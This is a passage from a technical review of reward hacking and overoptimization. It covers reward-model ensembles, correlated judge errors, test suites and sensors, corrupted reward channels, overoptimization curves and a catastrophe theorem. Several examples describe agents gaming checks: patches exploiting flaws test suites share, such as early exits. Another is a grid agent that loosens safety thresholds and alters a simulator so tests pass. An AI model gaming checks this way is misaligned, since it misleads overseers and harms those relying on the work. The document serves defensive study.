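$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2 .$$

The minimum and the penalized mean are pessimistic, because they give a low reward when the members disagree. Here are some made-up scores, with $\lambda=0.5$:

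| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Exploits an error in one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |
| Exploits an error that all five share | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Averaging the five members' scores ranks the answer that only one member overrates above the sound answer. The pessimistic rules correct this, but every rule still gives the highest reward to the answer that all five members overrate.

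Taking the minimum of several scores requires the scores to be comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula lets each reward model add its own constant for each prompt, so a model with a low constant could supply the minimum every time. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small extra training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. With sensors, the developer has to compare rewards rather than readings, because the pessimistic reading can be the highest one, as it is for the fitness agent's resting heart rate.

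Pessimism can also reject a new and better solution because a single member scores it too low. This brings back some of the limit on performance that Silver and Sutton object to in human prejudgement.

### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements. In the main experiments, each ensemble's members had 44 million parameters and differed only in their random seed. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

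They first generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization did not occur with the pessimistic rules, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles with more than four or five members did little better than smaller ones.

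Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from a different pretraining run scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did. Reward models built on the same pretrained model therefore tend to share errors.

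The effect on summaries was modest. With the largest reward models used in the ensembles, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, according to an even larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The reward models in an ensemble all shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. A policy trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad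 answers. Training can move the policy far from that boundary, to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Training several large reward models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as one shared model with several output layers or several small add-on modules. These save money by sharing the pretrained base, but Eisenstein's results suggest that many of the errors the models have in common come from that base.

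### Panels of language models

A model in training can exploit a panel of judges even when they are language models from different companies, which should differ more than copies of T5 with different seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had four models, including the one in training, judge whether answers to school mathematics problems were correct. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned reasoning templates that most of the panel accepted, even when the answer was wrong. In a separate run with a single judge, giving that judge the correct answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented accuracy from collapsing.

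Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often model judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per question. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

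A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between members' errors into an effective number of independent members:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. People disagreed on many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labelling products for online shops, where 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. That panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's was no better than its best judge.

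*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased. If the members share errors, reward hacking persists. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as for an answer that is two points better.

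Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges that each scored 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. No rule picked correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean. The model that produced the attempts solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could easily have missed a small advantage. Coste's pessimistic rules may have done better because many errors in Coste's experiment were specific to one member of the ensemble.

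### Tests, sensors and simulators

Suppose three test suites each accept 10% of bad patches, and the coding agent gets a reward only if all three accept its patch. This is the minimum rule applied to pass-or-fail checks. If the suites' errors are independent, all three accept a bad patch $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time.

Now suppose half of each suite's errors come from one shared flaw, such as trusting the exit status that the program reports. That flaw alone lets 5% of bad patches through all three suites, and coincidences among the other errors add only about 0.01%. Ten suites with the same flaw would still accept 5% of bad patches. They would also reject more good ones. If each suite independently rejects 5% of good patches, three suites together reject 14% and ten reject 40%.

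The same reasoning applies to sensors. If a user's watch, ring and chest strap give resting heart rates of 61, 60 and 48, the median is 60, and the faulty chest strap doesn't distort the result. But if the watch and ring use the same kind of optical sensor and both misread heart rate in the same way when skin is cold, the median will be wrong.

Coste and colleagues note that researchers often train ensembles of models to predict how an environment will respond, and use the ensemble's uncertainty to keep an agent away from situations the models don't cover. A robot's developer can also use several simulators. A robot that walks by exploiting faulty friction in one simulator will probably fall over in the others, unless they all simplify friction in the same way.

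### Why training finds the shared flaw

A 5% error rate on random bad patches may not be tolerable in training, because training favours whatever earns reward. A patch that exploits a flaw in only one suite earns nothing if the other two reject it, so training favours patches that exploit the flaw all three share, which earn the full reward every time.

Suppose 20% of the agent's early patches are good and the suites accept all of them. The suites also accept one in twenty of the other 80%, or 4% of all patches, so one in six accepted patches is bad. If training eliminated the rejected patches and raised the probability of every accepted patch in the same proportion, the agent would exploit the flaw about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

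Numerical scores have a similar problem. Suppose we generate $K$ answers and keep the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab show that, leaving aside any constant for the prompt, the mean overstates that answer's quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},\qquad v=\sigma^2\left(\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right),$$

if each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ and $K=1{,}000$, the limits are:

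| Ensemble | Most the score can overstate quality, on average |
|---|---|
| One member | 3.7 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Five independent members | 1.7 |

Training can also make a flaw more or less common than the simple calculation for patches suggests. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16% when all the problems shared the same one.

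This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When the wrong answer earns reward on one problem, it becomes more likely on the others, and when it fails, it becomes less likely. Results with a universal wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% across runs, and the median run ended slightly below the starting level. With a larger step size, the wrong answer became more likely in all ten runs.

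Li and colleagues also found that two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. If this holds for larger models, the coding agent's developer should block an early-exit trick that works in every repository before adding a test that is missing from one of them.

### Composite verifiable rewards

The members of an ensemble all try to measure the same thing. A composite reward instead combines checks on different things, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the required format. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used one for medical exam questions:

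$$R=R_{\text{correct}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{format}}.$$

The first penalty applies when the model answers in the space reserved for reasoning, and the second when it writes too much before that space. On questions like those used in training, the rate of these violations fell in two small models, from 23% to 5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 11% to 6% for Llama 3.2-3B. On a different set of questions, the Llama model's rate rose from 32% to 36%.

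These tests used only 200 questions from each set. Tarek and Beheshti detected violations with the same kinds of rules that the reward used, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the detectors. The weighted sum has the same weakness as Meta's reward for hearts, because a correct answer that incurs the first penalty can still earn more than a wrong answer with honest reasoning.

Adding a different kind of check can fix a specific weakness in a reward. In training experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code in its outputs, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong work. Adding a general style check stopped this.

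### The corrupted reward channel

An agent faces the same difficulty as the developer if it has to work out from its rewards alone which ones are wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If $R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, between 0 and 1, the robot sees only

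$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(R(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ is whatever distortion occurs in that state.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every reward function and every distortion is possible, no way of learning helps much in the worst case. Any agent's worst-case regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the distortion turns it back into the original reading. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. For example, a robot that reads a high reward in the shower can't tell whether being there is good or its sensor is broken. Over $t$ steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other.

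Knowing that only a few states are corrupt doesn't necessarily help an agent. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that accounts for corruption does almost as badly as possible.

Learning becomes possible when the agent can find out about one state while it is in another, for example from a person's evaluation. Suppose there are two states, and the information received in at most one of them is false. An agent that learns about each state only while in it reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1 or, if one reading is false, 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. If the agent instead receives information about both states in each one, and reads 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise the information would be false in both states.

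More generally, if at most $q$ states give false information, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With $q=2$, observations from five states are enough, because at least three of them are right. This also assumes the agent can reach all the states it needs.

For the coding agent, the equivalent of a safe state is a clean machine that reruns the patch, and for the fitness agent it might be an occasional measurement at a clinic. Without such a source, majority voting requires more sources when errors are shared. If one software fault can corrupt three trackers at once, $q$ is at least three, and the developer needs at least seven sources to be sure of a correct majority.

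### Choosing members and measuring shared errors

The combined reward models, tests or sensors should fail for different reasons. In the *SynthAVE* panel, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from the same family. For the coding agent, a developer might combine the project's own tests with a program that compares the old and new versions on random inputs. Three test suites that one language model wrote from the same bug report would probably all contain the same misreading of it.

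*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing verifiers before training by giving them many unusual inputs, comparing stricter and looser versions, and inspecting the cases where the two disagree. *Gaia2* tested its verifier by altering runs known to be correct, checking whether it accepted those that should still be correct and rejected those that should not.

To measure shared errors, the developer needs a sample of bad work that someone has identified independently, preferably work produced by the agent in training. If three test suites each accept 10% of 200 bad patches and their errors are independent, all three will accept 0.2 patches on average. If half of each suite's errors come from a shared flaw, all three will accept about ten. The correlation between two suites' errors is then about 0.47, and the three suites are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Counting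 the patches that all three accept is still useful, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three fail together.

### Signs that an ensemble is failing

A gap between the reward and a check that doesn't contribute to it is a useful warning sign. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model on deliberately flawed verifiers and scored every attempt with an exact verifier, which showed the gap at each step. Most developers have no exact verifier, but they can keep one good check out of the reward. That check should come from a different source from the reward. In Eisenstein's experiments, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble missed some reward hacking that a separate language model detected.

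Growing disagreement between members suggests the agent is exploiting individual ones. In Coste's runs with noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times when training used the mean, but only about 20% when it used the penalized mean. Low disagreement is harder to interpret, because it can mean the work is good or the members share a flaw. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that developers generally can't detect the errors a verifier accepts from what they observe during training alone.

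Developers can also count simple features of the agent's work. In Eisenstein's experiments, every reward model favoured lists and long summaries, but these were still visible in simple counts. For the coding agent, the developer could count early exits, changes to test settings and unusually long patches. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes another method, planting known flaws in the agent's environment and automatically flagging any use of them. If the agent starts using the planted flaws, it may also be exploiting others that nobody has found.

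## Estimating when further optimization makes things worse

Combining several tests or reward models doesn't remove the errors they share, and a policy trained for long enough tends to exploit them. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training. The best-known measurements of when further optimization makes things worse come from reward models that imitate human preferences, but several later results hold for any imperfect reward, including a test suite or a heart-rate reading.

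### Measured curves for reward models

Asking people for the true reward at every stage of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

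They optimized using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which they generated $n$ answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

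$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, because its slope is infinite there.

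Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $a-2bd=0$, so $d=a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$, so $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up constants:

| | Best-of-$n$, $a=1$, $b=0.1$ | Reinforcement learning, $a=1$, $b=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at $d=$ | 5 | 10.3 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 25 | 106 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Gold reward back to zero at $d=$ | 10 | 28 |

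Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at half the peak distance gives 85% of the maximum gain, and going to twice the peak distance gives 61%. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the corresponding figures are 75% and zero. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to $b$. If $b$ is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 106 to about 400, and if $b$ is 0.35, it moves to 41, so a rough estimate of $b$ doesn't help much in choosing a stopping point in advance.

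Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline came later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be badly wrong for the other.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh labels. If a run covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every round.

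The decline can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Whether a measured reward has the same curve

Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings on average

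$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, that is 0.8 points. The developer gets less than the proxy promised, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike any the proxy had trained on, such as very long ones from a proxy that had learned to favour length.

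Random errors in a fitness tracker should therefore slow progress without reversing it, but a tracker that the user can shake to raise its reading may well reverse it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Optimizing other proxies can make the true reward fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

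We have no good reason to expect a test suite to follow Gao's formulas. Its errors don't come from a lack of training data, and a coding agent may discover a trick such as early exit all at once. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models could not do.

### Limits from KL divergence and from comparisons

How far should a developer optimize, given a certain amount of preference data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model where each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain $\Delta$ over the base policy then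 satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this limit. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

The KL half takes only a few lines to derive. Let $Q$ be the distribution of true reward $R$ under the base policy, with mean $\mu$, and $P$ its distribution under the trained policy. A standard inequality holds for any function $f$:

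$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}].$$

Take $f=t(R-\mu)$ for some positive $t$. The left side becomes $t\Delta$. The divergence is at most $K$, and for a normal distribution the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

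This derivation does not use the proxy, so the limit is the same whether the proxy comes from raters, tests or sensors. Doubling the greatest possible gain takes four times the KL divergence. Replacing $f$ with $-f$ gives the same limit on how far the true reward can fall below the base policy's.

The argument also works for a true reward between 0 and 1, with $\sigma$ replaced by 1/2. Let the coding agent's true reward be the share of its patches that are sound. At a KL divergence of 0.08, that share can rise or fall by at most 20 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. An agent that writes thousands of tokens per task can easily reach that divergence.

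The half with $M$ depends on a fixed set of comparisons. In the model, $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, so this limit grows very slowly as comparisons are added. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

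A test suite can score any new patch, so this half doesn't apply to it. A test suite's limitation is its systematic error, which the model leaves out. The model's comparisons can be noisy, but they never consistently favour a worse answer.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish between them. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. In all these tests, they selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

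They recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, which is at most 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons. A developer should be careful about using that figure for reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses KL divergence much less efficiently.

### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

Perhaps a developer could avoid the problem by finding a simplified reward that is safe to optimize without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. That is, there must be no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

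$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

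The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies can be random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the reward function sets the weights. Unless the proxy's weights point in the same direction as the true reward's, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. This is still true among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because they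 leave room for such a change. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but that result doesn't cover a language model, which samples its actions at random and has a continuous range of policies.

The theorem does not assume human labels, so it applies to a coding agent's tests. But its standard is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the policies it misranks differ trivially or training would never reach them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only when the optimized policy is worse than the base policy.

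### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why training on a proxy reward often raises the true reward before lowering it. They represent a policy by how frequently it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves it along that face.

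Suppose the fitness agent makes at most one recommendation a day. The proxy assigns 2 to a walk and 1 to an early night, but the true values are 1 for the walk and 2 for the early night. Recommending nothing is worth 0 under both.

| Stage of training | Nothing | Walk | Early night | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent always recommends something | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
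| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the agent replaces idle days with walks, which is good for the user. Once there are no idle days left, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing early nights with walks, which lowers the true reward.

This suggests stopping training when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum rate, where $\theta$ is the largest angle that the developer thinks could separate the proxy's direction from the true reward's. In the example, the rate halves when the idle days run out. Since $\sin 30^\circ$ is one half, a developer whose $\theta$ is above 30° stops there. A developer who was confident that the angle was below 20° would carry on and, because the actual angle is 60°, make the user worse off.

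The rule uses only the proxy and the assumed angle, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that it prevents the true reward from falling if the assumed angle is large enough. They tested it on small simulated problems, such as grids and random environments of up to 512 states, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it stopped so cautiously that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

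The rewards were random, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real training runs go wrong. The rule would also be hard to apply to a coding agent, because there are far too many possible states to count visits to each one. The developer would have to estimate the angle from a sample of work whose true value they could judge reliably.

### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

A gradual decline gives the developer some warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where the decline was abrupt. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They did not use a reward model. They trained agents of very different sizes, and in some tasks also varied the training time or the precision of the agents'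 actions and observations.

In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a side road, and average speed was the proxy for short journeys. Small agents slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Larger agents stopped their own cars on the side road and let everyone else drive past at full speed, which can raise the average. Suppose merging slows ten cars to 80 km/h. If one car stops instead and the other nine drive at 100, the average speed is 90, even though the stopped car never arrives.

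Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across an agent's attempts, and found it was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. In the other cases the two tended to rise and fall together, even where more capable agents ended up with less true reward, so a developer who checked only this correlation would usually have seen little wrong.

Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no sooner than one with 1.2 billion. This result is compatible with Pan's because Gao's policies wrote single answers, while Pan's agents acted repeatedly in an environment, where greater skill made new strategies possible. The coding and fitness agents are more like Pan's. But Pan's networks were tiny by current standards, and some of the "true" rewards are debatable. In the insulin task, for example, the true reward was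 the cost of treatment and the proxy was the patient's health risk.

### The theorem on fixed outcome-based objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

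In their model, the designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values:

- $V_0$ is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless.
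- $\bar V$ is the value when a capable agent maximizes the best reward function chosen with the same lack of knowledge. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. The theorem gives the least information about the true reward $r^*$ that the proxy $\hat r$ must contain to avoid this:

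$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward behind $\bar V$. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a chosen outcome, for the easiest such outcome and averaged over possible environments.

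With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about what people want, and one comparison supplies at most one bit. The requirement is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome in each of about a billion different situations.

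Environmental reward does badly by this measure. A rule such as "count the outages" fits in a line of code. The agent can learn a great deal about the grid from sensor readings, but it learns nothing more from them about what the operator wants unless they include the operator's reactions.

The proof requires that the true rewards of different outcomes be independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is plainly false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome. But that argument assumes all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. If "the lights stay on" is one group, a competent agent can nearly always attain it. With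 $p_{\text{att}}=0.9$, the bound in the example falls to 2.6 bits.

The proof also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. But people have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach, and in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy themselves observe that the present state of the world usually carries information about human preferences. That paper also improves the definition of catastrophe. The earlier threshold can be as high as $V_0$, so a slight loss could count as catastrophic. The later definition starts from the value the world would have without the agent and measures how far the agent moves it toward the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, so a minor harm such as a broken vase scores close to zero.

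Marklund and colleagues also suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, but that much would be needed only to specify every detail. Picking out a safe outcome takes far less information unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. For example, seven bits are enough if one outcome in a hundred is safe.

The theorem covers only a reward fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the reward from human feedback as a possible solution. This is close to Silver and Sutton's reply about paperclips, though neither paper proves that updating would be fast enough. Another theorem in the paper, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimization that together do better than $V_0$. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find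 them.

The theorem is a good reason not to give a very capable agent a simple reward and unlimited time. But developers can't use it to decide when to stop a particular run, because nobody can measure $p_{\text{att}}$ or $\bar V$ for a real environment.

### What a developer can measure without a gold reward

Researchers can make some useful measurements before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a four-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The true reward depended on whether the explanation cited the inputs that actually determined the decision. The researchers first ran each flawed verifier on prepared explanations of known quality. They recorded its selection error, which is how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

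One verifier checked only that the cited inputs were enough to settle the decision. It had a selection error of 21% and tended to score too high, because citing almost every input always passed the check. Training against it produced that behaviour, and the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true reward rose to 0.87.

Another verifier checked only whether the stated decision was right, and its selection error was 50%, the same as chance. Nearly every attempt soon earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The measurements made beforehand, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure each verifier would produce, but not reliably how much damage it would do, which varied between models and training set-ups.

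During training, a developer can follow several quantities without knowing the true reward:

| Quantity | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting policy | Limits the possible gain or loss while it is small | Soon rules out nothing for long tasks, and isn't comparable between methods |
| Proxy reward gained per unit of movement | A falling rate is a reason to check the work, as in Karwowski's rule | Gives a stopping point only with a trustworthy limit on the angle |
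| Share of tasks where every attempt gets the same reward | Shows when the reward has stopped teaching the agent anything | Can't distinguish good work from successful cheating |
| Difference between the agent's actions and a trusted policy's | May reveal a sudden change of strategy | Also flags new strategies that are better |

Pan and colleagues tested the last of these by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent known to behave acceptably. They measured how often a problematic agent got a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Their detectors reached up to 89% on some tasks, but each fell below 60% on at least one of the five.

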